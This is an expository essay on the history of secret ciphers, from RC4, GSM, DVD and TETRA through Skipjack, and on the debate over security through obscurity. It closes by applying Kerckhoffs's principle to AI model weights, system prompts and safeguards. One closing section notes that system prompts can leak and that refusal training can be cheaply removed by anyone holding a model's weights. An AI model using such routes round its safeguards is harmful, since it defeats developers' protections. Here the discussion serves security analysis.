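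Few people sent the same message millions of times in 1994, but web browsers later began to do so automatically. When a user logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a short secret that the browser sends with every request to identify the user. Anyone who recovers the cookie can pose as that user. A malicious web page can make the browser send a huge number of requests, all containing the same cookie.

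In March 2013 AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues announced two attacks on TLS that relied on this kind of repetition. They had generated keystreams from 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) random keys and measured the biases in each of the first 256 bytes. The first attack combined all of those biases. The second used patterns that Fluhrer and McGrew had found in pairs of neighbouring bytes throughout the keystream. Researchers made further improvements in 2015.

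| Attack on TLS | What it exposed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, single bytes | Up to 220 bytes near the start of a connection | About 2³⁰ connections (1.1 billion), though 2²⁴ (17 million) were enough for some bytes |
| 2013, pairs of bytes | 16 bytes anywhere in a connection | About 10 × 2³⁰ encryptions (10.7 billion), or 6 × 2³⁰ (6.4 billion) for an even chance |
| March 2015 | Passwords | About 2²⁶ encryptions (67 million) |
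| July 2015 | A web cookie | About 9 × 2²⁷ requests (1.2 billion) |

At the time of the 2013 attacks, RC4 protected about half of all TLS traffic, partly because security experts had been recommending it. Researchers had recently found attacks on the main alternative, CBC mode, which is a way of using block ciphers, and RC4 was immune to them. AlFardan and colleagues advised people to stop using RC4 in TLS and either return to properly patched versions of CBC mode or move to newer methods. Discarding the first part of the keystream would have stopped their first attack, but they considered this impractical because every browser and server would have had to make the change in the same way.

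The researchers did not think ordinary users were in significant danger yet, but they expected the attacks to improve and had told the affected companies in advance. Microsoft turned RC4 off by default for TLS in the preview of Windows 8.1, Opera changed how its browser behaved, and Google worked on adding a newer method to Chrome.

In February 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published RFC 7465, which forbids the use of RC4 in any version of TLS. No one had demonstrated a full attack in practice until that July, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could decrypt a cookie within 75 hours if the victim's browser sent roughly 4,450 requests every second. Their related attack on WPA took less than an hour and let them read packets and insert forged ones.

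Mantin also returned to RC4 in 2015 with an attack on SSL based on a less famous part of the 2001 paper, which describes a class of weak keys whose patterns survive into the keystream. Fluhrer and colleagues had calculated that about one in 17 million 128-bit keys is of the most common weak kind. Hashing stops an attacker from producing weak keys on purpose, but some still occur by chance, and a popular website uses many millions of keys.

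The TLS attacks exploited a weakness in RC4 itself, not careless key handling. TLS gave RC4 a fresh, well-mixed key for each connection, and the keystream still leaked information. In that sense, the cipher was broken between 2001 and 2015, at least seven years after the 1994 leak.

### RC4 in Windows

The ban covered only TLS. In 2026, Microsoft was still removing RC4 from Kerberos, which Windows networks use to check who may log in to which service. It was doing this to stop attackers from cracking the passwords of service accounts, according to Petri's *Microsoft Begins Phasing Out RC4 in Kerberos to Block Credential-Cracking Attacks*. The weakness comes from how the RC4 version of Kerberos turns a password into a key, and has little to do with biased keystreams. The conversion takes only one fast calculation, so someone who obtains an encrypted login ticket can test guesses very quickly.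 The AES version is designed to make each guess much slower.

Microsoft's first update, in January 2026, helped administrators find where their networks still relied on RC4. In April, AES became the default for accounts without an explicit encryption setting, although administrators could still reverse the change, according to Microsoft's *Phase 2 of Kerberos RC4 hardening begins*. The July update removed that option, according to Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026). RC4 could still be used after that, because in June Microsoft (2026) had told organisations that still depended on it to either fix those systems or explicitly configure them as exceptions.

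### What did seven years of secrecy change?

On one reading of this history, secrecy kept people from learning about flaws they needed to know about. Finney spotted the problem in the key setup four days after the code appeared, and within about a year Roos and Wagner had shown that it caused measurable weaknesses. If RSA had published RC4 in 1987, someone might have found these weaknesses by the end of the 1980s, well before SSL or WEP existed.

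RSA may have known about the flaw before the public did, if Back was right that Kocher had found it while working there. Back, writing a year after Kocher's reply to Roos, was unsure of the timing and placed the discovery before the leak, "or at least" before RSA began discussing RC4 in public. On 29 September 1995, RSA itself claimed to have known for over a year, but the leak had happened less than 13 months earlier, so the company could have learned of the flaw before or after it.

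In the summer 1994 issue of its newsletter, *Ciphertext* (1994), which went out around August, RSA Data Security announced that its laboratory had just finished a thorough review of RC4. The reviewers had found "no reason to question the security of RC4 analytically" and thought an attacker would struggle to do better than trying every key. Customers could read the details only under a nondisclosure agreement. Either RSA's researchers discovered the weakness in the few weeks after the newsletter, or they already knew about it and thought it too small to affect the conclusion. The second seems more likely, since even the version made public in 1995 saved an attacker only a few bits of key search.

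Robert van der Meulen (2000) wrote on a security mailing list that RSA had kept RC4 secret partly because it knew the cipher had flaws. He gave no evidence, and the claim is doubtful because RSA had treated the design as a trade secret since 1987. When Gilmore pressed Bidzos about the secrecy before the leak, Bidzos called it a "business decision". A fairer criticism is that the secrecy let RSA call the cipher sound in public and share the qualifications only with its customers.

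The opposite reading, that secrecy protected users from attackers for seven years, is partly true of the 40-bit version. Volunteers broke an SSL session within a year of getting the code, and organising the search would have been harder if each of them had needed a licensed toolkit. But needing a licensed toolkit would not have delayed an intelligence agency.

For users with long keys, the seven years of secrecy probably made very little difference. The attacks that eventually worked needed millions of packets under related keys or a billion encrypted copies of the same secret, and the products of the early 1990s rarely produced either. One contributor to the Cypherpunks list noted that Lotus Notes, one of the best-known of those products, avoided the weaknesses known by then because it did not encrypt recognisable text with the first few bytes of keystream. Its users would have been just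 as safe from those weaknesses if RSA had published the design.

The first reading is therefore the stronger one, but it depends on people acting on what they learn. Netscape brought SSL to market after the leak, and the designers of WEP chose RC4 about two years after Roos and Wagner had posted their warnings on a public newsgroup. *Fragmentation Attack in Practice*, a later paper on breaking WEP, blames WEP's designers for too little thought or research. The large bias in the second byte was public from 2001, but TLS allowed RC4 for another 14 years. Most of the harm came from using RC4 when its weaknesses were already public.

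The earlier secrecy may still have contributed to the mistake in WEP. RSA gave licensees advice on safe use along with the toolkit. After September 1994, an engineer could take the leaked code from the internet and get a working cipher in an afternoon without seeing that advice, and the code came with no instructions on how to choose keys. A published specification would normally have included the warnings with the algorithm.

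## Do other secret ciphers tell the same story?

With a long key, RC4 stayed usable for at least seven years after its design leaked. Most of the other well-known secret ciphers did worse. Several were broken within months of becoming public, and researchers had broken one before the public knew anything about its design. But some of these ciphers were deliberately weak because of export rules, which makes it harder to blame secrecy for their failure.

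### Phones, films and travel cards

GSM, the European digital mobile phone system, needed a cipher for the radio link between a phone and the nearest mast. Its designers produced A5/1 in 1987 and A5/2, a weaker version for export, in 1989. They showed the designs only to companies that promised confidentiality. A rough outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno worked out both complete designs from an ordinary phone.

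Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green broke A5/2 in the same month its design came out, and found it weak enough to break in real time on cheap equipment. A5/1 lasted a few months longer, until Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir announced an attack in December 1999. After one very large preparatory calculation, their attack let a PC find a key in about a second from the keystream of a two-minute call.

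The weakness of A5/2 was deliberate, but people still disagree about whether A5/1 was also weakened on purpose. A5/1 has a 64-bit key, and many networks fixed ten of those bits at zero, which left an attacker with about a thousandth of the keys to try. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* lists A5/1 with GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data, as weak "arguably by design". The evidence of deliberate weakening is stronger for GEA-1, because its 64-bit key gives only about 40 bits of protection and the flaw responsible is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

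The film industry adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) for DVDs in 1996. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released a program that unscrambled the discs. They had learned the design from a poorly protected software DVD player. Within weeks Frank Stevenson showed that CSS was far weaker than even its 40-bit key implied, and that a home computer could recover a disc's key in under a minute. The short key suited the export rules of the time, but the other weaknesses came from poor design. Even a strong cipher could not have solved another problem, which was that every player contained the keys the industry was trying to keep secret from the players' owners.

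Crypto-1 protected the MIFARE Classic, a chip that Philips introduced in 1994. Transport operators later used the chip in London's Oyster card and its Dutch equivalent. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented much of the cipher's design, which they had traced from microscope photographs of the chip's layers. By March 2008 a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen had the whole algorithm and could clone cards. NXP, which had taken over Philips's chip business, sued to stop the group from publishing and lost. Nothing suggests that anyone weakened Crypto-1 on purpose. It had to fit on a tiny, cheap chip, and its 48-bit key would have become too short even if the design had been good.

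### Police radios

TETRA is a radio system that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) made it a standard in 1995. ETSI published the rules the radios use to communicate but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a strict nondisclosure agreement. The four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all take an 80-bit key. TEA2 is for emergency services in Europe and TEA3 for those elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 are for commercial users and for customers whom export rules bar from the stronger versions.

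*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) gave the first thorough public analysis of the algorithms. The three researchers, who work for the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, had extracted them from a Motorola radio. According to Midnight Blue's published timeline, they began in January 2021 and contacted the Dutch government's cyber-security centre that December. They then waited more than a year and a half before going public, so that manufacturers and users could prepare.

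TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary laptop can search in less than a minute. Midnight Blue found that the reduction "serves no other purpose" than to weaken the key.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, defended the design in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that TEA1 had to be weak to qualify for export, declined to call this a backdoor, and thought that a 32-bit key had probably been enough 25 years earlier. The last claim is hard to accept, because at the pace of the 1995 search for a 40-bit RC4 key, a search would have covered the same share of 32-bit keys in about 45 minutes. Midnight Blue answered the claim by running its attack on a laptop from 1998.

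Plenty of people already knew about the short key. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zero Day that the manufacturers knew. According to Crypto Museum, one of TEA1's developers said the reduction was clearly visible in the specification. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) points to a leaked diplomatic cable from 2006 about Italian radios for Iran, which described their encryption as "less than 40-bits". The researchers' slides, Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), suggest the most capable adversaries probably had the specifications too, through manufacturers in their own countries or through theft.

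The secrecy mainly hurt the customers. Operators of pipelines, railways and power grids thought they had bought an 80-bit cipher. The export version of RC4 also had a weak key, but anyone could find out that it was 40 bits long. Alich and colleagues point out that ETSI could have met the export rules with an openly declared 32-bit key.

Midnight Blue reported five flaws. Three were in secret algorithms: one in TEA1 and two in the algorithms that TETRA uses to authenticate radios and disguise their identities. Murgatroyd mistakenly told Zero Day that only the TEA1 flaw concerned the secret algorithms. The remaining two flaws were in the published protocol, as he said, and one of them was critical because it let attackers decrypt messages whichever cipher a network used. Anyone could have read that part of the standard since the 1990s, yet nobody had published either flaw. Researchers may have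 avoided TETRA because they could not study the whole system, but publishing the protocol was not enough to bring it the scrutiny it needed.

By the time of the interview, ETSI had designed three replacements, TEA5 to TEA7, and intended to keep them secret because, Murgatroyd said, governments strongly recommended it. ETSI soon decided to publish them instead. ETSI (2023) said in November that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws "before widespread deployment occurs". It published the designs in *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specification* (2024), so this time outsiders could learn from the specification that TEA7 takes a 192-bit key but gives only 56 bits of protection.

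TEA3 has done much better than TEA1. Midnight Blue had noticed that the table TEA3 uses to replace one byte with another oddly gives the same output for two different inputs. A cryptographer told Zero Day that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within about a year.

Alich and colleagues studied TEA3 in depth and found that its 80-bit key register behaves like two linked 40-bit registers, so its contents repeat after about 2⁴⁰ steps instead of a possible 2⁸⁰. This would give an attacker a shortcut to about three-quarters of all keys if the frame number that TETRA feeds into the cipher were at least 32 bits long, but it is 29 bits long, and the researchers found no practical attack.

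TEA1 and TEA3 come close to a controlled comparison, because the same expert committee designed both in the same period and ETSI kept both secret for about 28 years. Outsiders broke TEA1 as soon as they saw it, while TEA3 survived its first thorough examination. Since both ciphers were secret, secrecy cannot explain the difference, but the committee's instructions to make TEA1 weak can.

Users who needed more protection could add end-to-end encryption on top of the TETRA ciphers, as both Murgatroyd and Midnight Blue advised. In August 2025 Midnight Blue presented flaws in one such proprietary system, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). The researchers had extracted it from a Sepura radio and found a version that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* treats this weakening, too, as deliberate.

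The abstract of the researchers' Black Hat talk, *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025), gives seven new flaws, three of them critical, while The Stack reported six, four of them critical. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers found the fix for the critical protocol flaw from 2023 insufficient.

### A secret cipher that held

The best counterexample is the NSA's Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in April 1993 for telephones and other equipment. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Because the design was secret, the government invited eleven outside experts to inspect it and report their conclusions to the public, and five accepted.

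*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how the reviewers evaluated Skipjack. They met for three days in June, worked separately for a month, met again in July and published on 28 July. Skipjack's designer explained the reason for each feature to them. They ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff, looked for weak keys, and tried differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method that traces how small changes to a message affect the encrypted text. One reviewer compared Skipjack with secret NSA ciphers he already knew.

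The reviewers admitted that they didn't have time to evaluate Skipjack on the scale that the NSA had, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year.

The panel saw no significant risk that a shortcut attack could break Skipjack, or that a brute-force search could do so within 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, each extra bit adds 18 months of protection, so it would take 36 years for a search of Skipjack's keys to become as cheap as a search of DES keys was in 1993.

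The third conclusion was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on the secrecy of its design. The panel had assumed throughout that an attacker would know the algorithm. Like RSA, the government was using secrecy to protect its own interests. Anyone with the design could have built compatible devices without the police access, and other countries could have learned techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information.

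The panel was right about the cipher, though sceptics had good reason to doubt a five-week review on the NSA's premises, with evidence that nobody else could check. The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and within days Eli Biham, Shamir and colleagues had published attacks on shortened versions. They soon found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key, but it did not extend to the full version. A one-round margin looks thin, so either the NSA was lucky or it knew precisely how many rounds it needed.

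The Clipper chip failed in a part of the system outside its secret cipher, Skipjack. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat police access by making the chip accept a bogus access field, because only a 16-bit checksum protected the field. He did not need to know how Skipjack worked. The panel that reviewed Skipjack had put off judging the rest of the system until a later report.

### A public design that failed

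Publication does not guarantee a sound design either. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a method for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They hoped it would resist even a quantum computer. A version called SIKE entered the American government's competition for quantum-resistant standards in 2017 and was still under consideration in July 2022.

At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a 1997 theorem that was in print before SIDH existed, but few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them.

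The failure did little damage. SIKE had not become a standard, and when Google and Cloudflare tried it in 2019, they combined it with an established method that would have protected the connection anyway.

| Cipher | Years secret | How the design came out | Time from publication to a serious break | Deliberately weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC4, long keys | 1987–1994 | Probably reverse engineering of software | At least seven years | No evidence |
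| A5/2 | 1989–1999 | Reverse engineering of a phone | Less than a month | Yes |
| A5/1 | 1987–1999 (outline leaked in 1994) | Reverse engineering of a phone | Less than a year | Disputed |
| CSS | 1996–1999 | Reverse engineering of a software player | Weeks | Short key only |
| Crypto-1 | 1994–2008 | Photographs of a chip, then further analysis | Months | No evidence |
| TEA1 | 1995–2023 | Reverse engineering of a radio | None: design and break came out together | Yes |
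| TEA3 | 1995–2023 | Reverse engineering of a radio | No practical attack found | Suspected, not shown |
| Skipjack | 1987–1998 | Declassified | Full version resisted | No |
| SIDH/SIKE | Never | Published by its designers in 2011 | 11 years | No |

### Ciphers that nobody hears about

Five of the eight secret designs in the table were broken within a year of publication, but that doesn't mean five in eight secret ciphers are weak. Researchers choose targets that are widely used or already under suspicion, and a break attracts far more attention than a failed attempt. Outsiders could test Skipjack only because the NSA released it. According to Brickell and colleagues, Skipjack was representative of a family of ciphers the agency had developed around 1980 to protect classified information. Other members of that family may be just as strong, but they are missing from the record because nobody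 outside the agency has been able to examine them.

Some failures are missing from the public record too, since an intelligence agency that breaks a cipher has reason to keep quiet. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but conceded that an agency would not announce one. An attacker can decrypt TEA1 traffic from a recording alone, which leaves no trace. The public record may therefore overstate or understate how often secret ciphers fail, and nobody outside the agencies can tell which.

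It is also hard to tell whether secrecy makes ciphers weak, because a designer who has to weaken a cipher without telling the customers must keep the design secret. Otherwise, anyone who read it would see the weakness. Secrecy allowed ETSI to sell TEA1 as a strong cipher, but it did not make TEA1 weak. Crypto-1 was limited by a tight hardware budget, and CSS was poorly designed. Publishing them would have helped only if someone had then been willing to pay for a better cipher.

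This distinction hardly matters to a buyer. TEA1 and TEA3 came from the same institute with the same advertised key length, and a customer who could not see the designs had no way to tell that TEA1 provided almost no security. A secret design is therefore a reasonable warning sign even if secrecy does not cause weakness.

A fair comparison would also need to include the failure rate of public designs, which is high. The competition that SIKE entered began with 69 accepted candidates, and researchers broke several of them within weeks. The main difference is that most of those designs failed before anyone depended on them, whereas TEA1 had been in use for more than 25 years when it was broken.

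How long a design stayed secret had little to do with how good it was. People could study CSS and RC4 as software on an ordinary computer, and CSS stayed secret for three years and RC4 for seven. The designs inside phones, travel cards and radios stayed secret for between 10 and 28 years. TETRA's licence terms required manufacturers to protect the algorithms against extraction, which probably explains how long they stayed secret better than the quality of the ciphers does.

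### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a short draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued against hiding flaws. They said that open discussion exposes weaknesses a designer has missed, lets users protect themselves, and pressures companies to make repairs. Attackers share what they know because it earns them status, so professionals who keep a flaw quiet are mostly keeping it from other defenders.

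Their example came from Bellovin's own work. He had found a serious weakness in the internet's system for looking up addresses but held back his paper on it until 1995. In the meantime attackers learned of the problem, and Bellovin and Bush thought withholding the paper had probably delayed a cryptographic fix.

They still favoured giving manufacturers a short private warning, much as Midnight Blue later did. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* describes a similar preference for staged disclosure among security researchers today. The draft is an argument from experience and does not include a count of how often secrecy helped or hurt. It also deals mainly with known flaws, but a company that hides a design may not know of any flaws in it.

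Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making flaws easier or harder to find should help attackers and defenders equally. He repeated the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

The argument starts from what engineers know about testing large programs. Testers find the obvious bugs first and then need longer and longer to find each of the rest. If a bug has a probability Eᵢ of showing up in any one test, the chance that it is still undetected after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up the bugs that remain gives, over a wide range of t, a simple approximation for the chance E that the next test will cause a failure:

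E ≈ K/t

K depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times as much testing leaves a system that fails a tenth as often.

Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested with the code and only the attackers have to work without it, the attackers' success rate falls from K/t to K/λt. But if the defenders also had to test without the code, they have done the equivalent of only t/λ of testing with it and have left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel, and the rate is K/t again.

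With λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, for example, an open system might fail once in 10,000 hours of attack. In a closed system, the same testing finds only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would in an open one. More bugs remain, but attackers are also five times slower, so they still need about 10,000 hours to cause a failure.

Anderson did not think real systems were so evenly balanced. His proof assumes that a system has enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He compared the result to a theorem in economics that every well-designed auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold mobile phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums, and the theorem is useful mainly for identifying which conditions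 made the difference.

Several of the conditions on Anderson's list favor either openness or secrecy. Hostile testers find more flaws than paid ones do. When Sky scrambled the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally put considerable effort into breaking the system. Vendors may suppress bug reports to protect their image, and the American government prefers to hear about some flaws before the public so that its agencies can use them.

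Flaws can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had attracted little outside attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.

A large number of bugs can also favour the attacker. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and has only about a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one that the attacker uses.

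Eric Rescorla, who had checked the leaked RC4 code in 1994, used this kind of reasoning to reach a conclusion that conflicts with Bellovin and Bush's. He concluded that if flaws are numerous and unrelated, disclosing and fixing one hardly improves the software, but attackers learn how to break into every copy that its owner has not yet updated.

Anderson's assumptions fit ciphers poorly. RC4 fills about a page and has a handful of flaws, too few to analyze statistically. Nobody can fix a cipher as soon as a flaw is found, either, because millions of devices have to change together, as RC4's slow removal from TLS showed.

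The most doubtful assumption is that secrecy slows both sides equally. If it makes the defenders' search for flaws λ_D times harder and the attackers' search λ_A times harder, the same reasoning gives a failure rate of (λ_D/λ_A) × K/t. Secrecy then helps only if it hinders attackers more than defenders.

Secrecy probably hindered TETRA's defenders more than its attackers. Foreign intelligence services could get the specifications or take a radio apart, whereas independent researchers needed a grant, about a year of work and a willingness to face legal trouble. Skipjack is the opposite case. Secrecy hindered its defenders relatively little because the NSA's own evaluators, who were among the best in the world, had full access.

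### How many tries does the enemy get?

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, asked why soldiers believe in secrecy when computer experts warn against it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder, but badly once someone has survived it, seen a companion fall in, or read about it on the internet. Hiding a defence is therefore most useful when attackers get few tries, learn little from each one and cannot share what they learn.

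Software usually fails all three conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes to a forbidden function, eleven of which make the program freeze permanently. The risk of a freeze would deter someone with a single copy, but a hacker with many copies can try every route and post the one that works online.

Encryption has the same problem, because an eavesdropper who has recorded a message can attack it repeatedly. Secret keys work better because each user has a different one. Someone who breaks Bob's key has to start over with Alice's, so in Swire's terms the attack on each new key is a first attempt.

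CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to a later version of Swire's paper, argues that he slightly missed the point. Cryptographers keep secrets too, but they choose them carefully. Keys are easy to vary from place to place, and one can calculate how long an enemy will take to guess a random key, which nobody can do for an algorithm. The military often has no such choice, since a troopship's route across the ocean cannot be encrypted. This argument fits Swire's own account of keys better than the criticism suggests, and it explains why a design is usually a worse secret to depend on than a key.

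Swire also allowed for exceptions. Before the 1920s the best codebreakers could read almost anything, and a government with a weak cipher gained something by hiding its design. The Allies made progress against Enigma, the German cipher machine, only after spies had supplied details of how it worked. Users who need very high security and do not fully trust a public algorithm might therefore prefer to hide both the design and the key. This is practical for an army, but on the internet strangers have to use the same system to communicate, so too many people need to know the design.

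According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's final version, from 2004, weighed how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. He favoured openness where attackers gain little and defenders gain a lot, and secrecy where the reverse is true. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but noted that the model ranks these effects only as high or low, without numbers. On a security mailing list, Dave Aitel objected to one of Swire's examples because an attacker can run a program as often as needed. Swire replied that this is not true of a program on someone else's computer, which an outsider may be able to access only occasionally.

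Anyone who bought RSA's toolkit, or a product that contained RC4, could run the cipher on their own computer without limit and without RSA knowing. One successful attempt at reverse engineering revealed the entire design, and a single anonymous post then made it public. By Swire's criteria, secrecy could delay a determined attacker but could not give lasting protection.

Customers could even have found RC4's largest bias without knowing the design. The second byte of the keystream is zero too often, and someone who did not know where to look could have noticed this in about 10,000 keystreams. A 1990 computer could have generated that many within about a minute. If anyone found the bias before Mantin and Shamir, they did not disclose it.

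For long keys, attackers could do little with the disclosed algorithm at the time, while defenders got early warnings from Finney, Roos and Wagner. Under Swire's model, this is a case where openness is better. The 40-bit version is less clear, because the leak made it easier to search for keys and users already knew about the key-length limit.

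## Are a model's weights like a key or like a design?

Writers who apply the lesson of RC4 to AI usually treat a closed model as a secret design. This comparison fits the model's architecture and training methods well. Engineers choose them, every copy of the model depends on them, and an engineer who moves to a rival can remember the main ideas. A company whose architecture leaks loses a commercial advantage, much as RSA did in 1994.

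An AI lab whose architecture leaked would lose less than RSA did. RC4's design was the whole product, so anyone with the leaked page of code had a working cipher. A model's architecture does nothing useful until someone has gathered data, paid for computers and trained it. That work produces the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, who wrote that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites".

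### What a leak would expose

| | Key | Cipher design | Message | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares it | One pair of correspondents | Every user of the cipher | Sender and receiver | Every user of the model, through the developer's servers |
| What a thief gains | Messages encrypted with that key | Knowledge of how the cipher works | The content | A working model |
| What the owner can do afterwards | Choose a new key at once | Replace the software everywhere | Nothing | Train a new model, while the stolen copy keeps working |

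A model's weights resemble the key, the design and the message of a cipher system in different ways. A single disclosure loses everything, as with a key, and all users depend on the same weights, as they do on a design. But a thief takes a key only to unlock something else, while a thief who takes weights wants the weights themselves, and in that respect they are most like the message. When a company encrypts its stored weights, they are literally the message, and a short key protects them.

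Changing the encryption key after a model's weights are stolen does not undo the theft, just as a new key protects the next message but not one that has already been read. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen ones. A stolen copy loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps all its abilities.

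Kerckhoffs might have compared weights to an army's code dictionary, which was bulky, slow to compile and the same for everyone who used it. He did not want an army to depend on keeping the dictionary secret. Weights have the same drawbacks, which should worry anyone who plans to keep them secret for years. But officers carried the dictionary into battle, whereas an AI company can keep its weights on its own servers and those of a few partners, so far fewer people could lose them.

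### Sixteen bytes and two terabytes

A 128-bit key is 16 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper. RC4's source code fits in one email, which is how it reached the Cypherpunks list. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, as much space as 125 billion such keys.

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Moving them would take about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Some models are larger, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, though this usually lowers its quality somewhat.

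| What someone copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 16 bytes | Under a millionth of a second | About 13 millionths of a second |
| A trillion weights at half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 2.4 trillion weights at two bytes each | 4.8 terabytes | 10.7 hours | 44 days |

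The size of the weights gives AI companies an advantage that RSA never had. RSA could not have noticed one page of code leaving in an email, but an AI company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights and investigate any transfer that lasts for days. The advantage is modest, because gigabit connections are common in data centres and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle forbids in a model

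The reference article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* divides a cipher into the key, which an analyst may assume is secret, and everything else, which the opponent may know. The message is neither. An army that uses a published cipher still keeps its messages secret, and Kerckhoffs never suggested that it shouldn't. A company does not break the rule merely by keeping its weights secret.

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) stretches Kerckhoffs's principle further. It argues that language models violate the principle unless the organisation using them built them in-house and fully understands them. But a system can stay secure against an enemy who knows how it works even if its owner understands little of it. A bank that cannot explain a model's answers has good reason to keep the model out of critical systems, but that reason doesn't come from Kerckhoffs's principle.

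The principle does apply to safeguards. A filter that works only because users don't know which words it looks for is security by obscurity, and it would fail as soon as someone published the list. The principle also applies to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses, warns developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Users can work out many of the prompt's rules just by using the model.

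In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A customer who reads the prompt gains very little if the bank's own systems enforce the limit, but if only the chatbot enforces it, the bank has a problem whether or not the prompt leaks. OWASP's 2026 list extends the warning to all hidden text a developer supplies to a model, and SecureFlag advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover that text.

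The law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, by contrast, lists system prompts alongside weights and training data among a developer's "crown jewels". Both views can be right. Like RC4's design, a prompt may be worth hiding from competitors even though no safeguard should depend on hiding it.

Refusal training fits neither comparison neatly. Its general methods are public, and reading about them does not remove a model's refusals. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) estimate in *Open-Access AI* that this would cost a determined attacker less than $200. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt the model to a new task. The safeguard depends more on who controls the weights than on secrecy about how it works, so a developer can explain it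 publicly but cannot expect it to last once others have the weights.

### How far the case for transparency reaches

Peter Hall, Olivia Mundahl and Sunoo Park of New York University wrote the fullest published comparison of the two fields, *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They draw three parallels. The first concerns threat models, which are statements of which attacks a system can withstand, under what conditions, and which it does not protect against. Computer systems and AI models are both too complex for anyone to certify as simply "secure", so they want AI developers to describe the limits of their systems as carefully as the guarantees. They think the field has so far described the guarantees better.

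The second parallel is the value of "many eyes". Outsiders find faults that insiders miss, but they must be allowed to look, and someone must act on their reports. Software companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, but many now pay them. The three think AI developers are repeating the earlier, more hostile stage. The third parallel is public trust. Few people can judge a cipher or an AI model for themselves, but many have to depend on one, so they need standards, certificates and independent tests.

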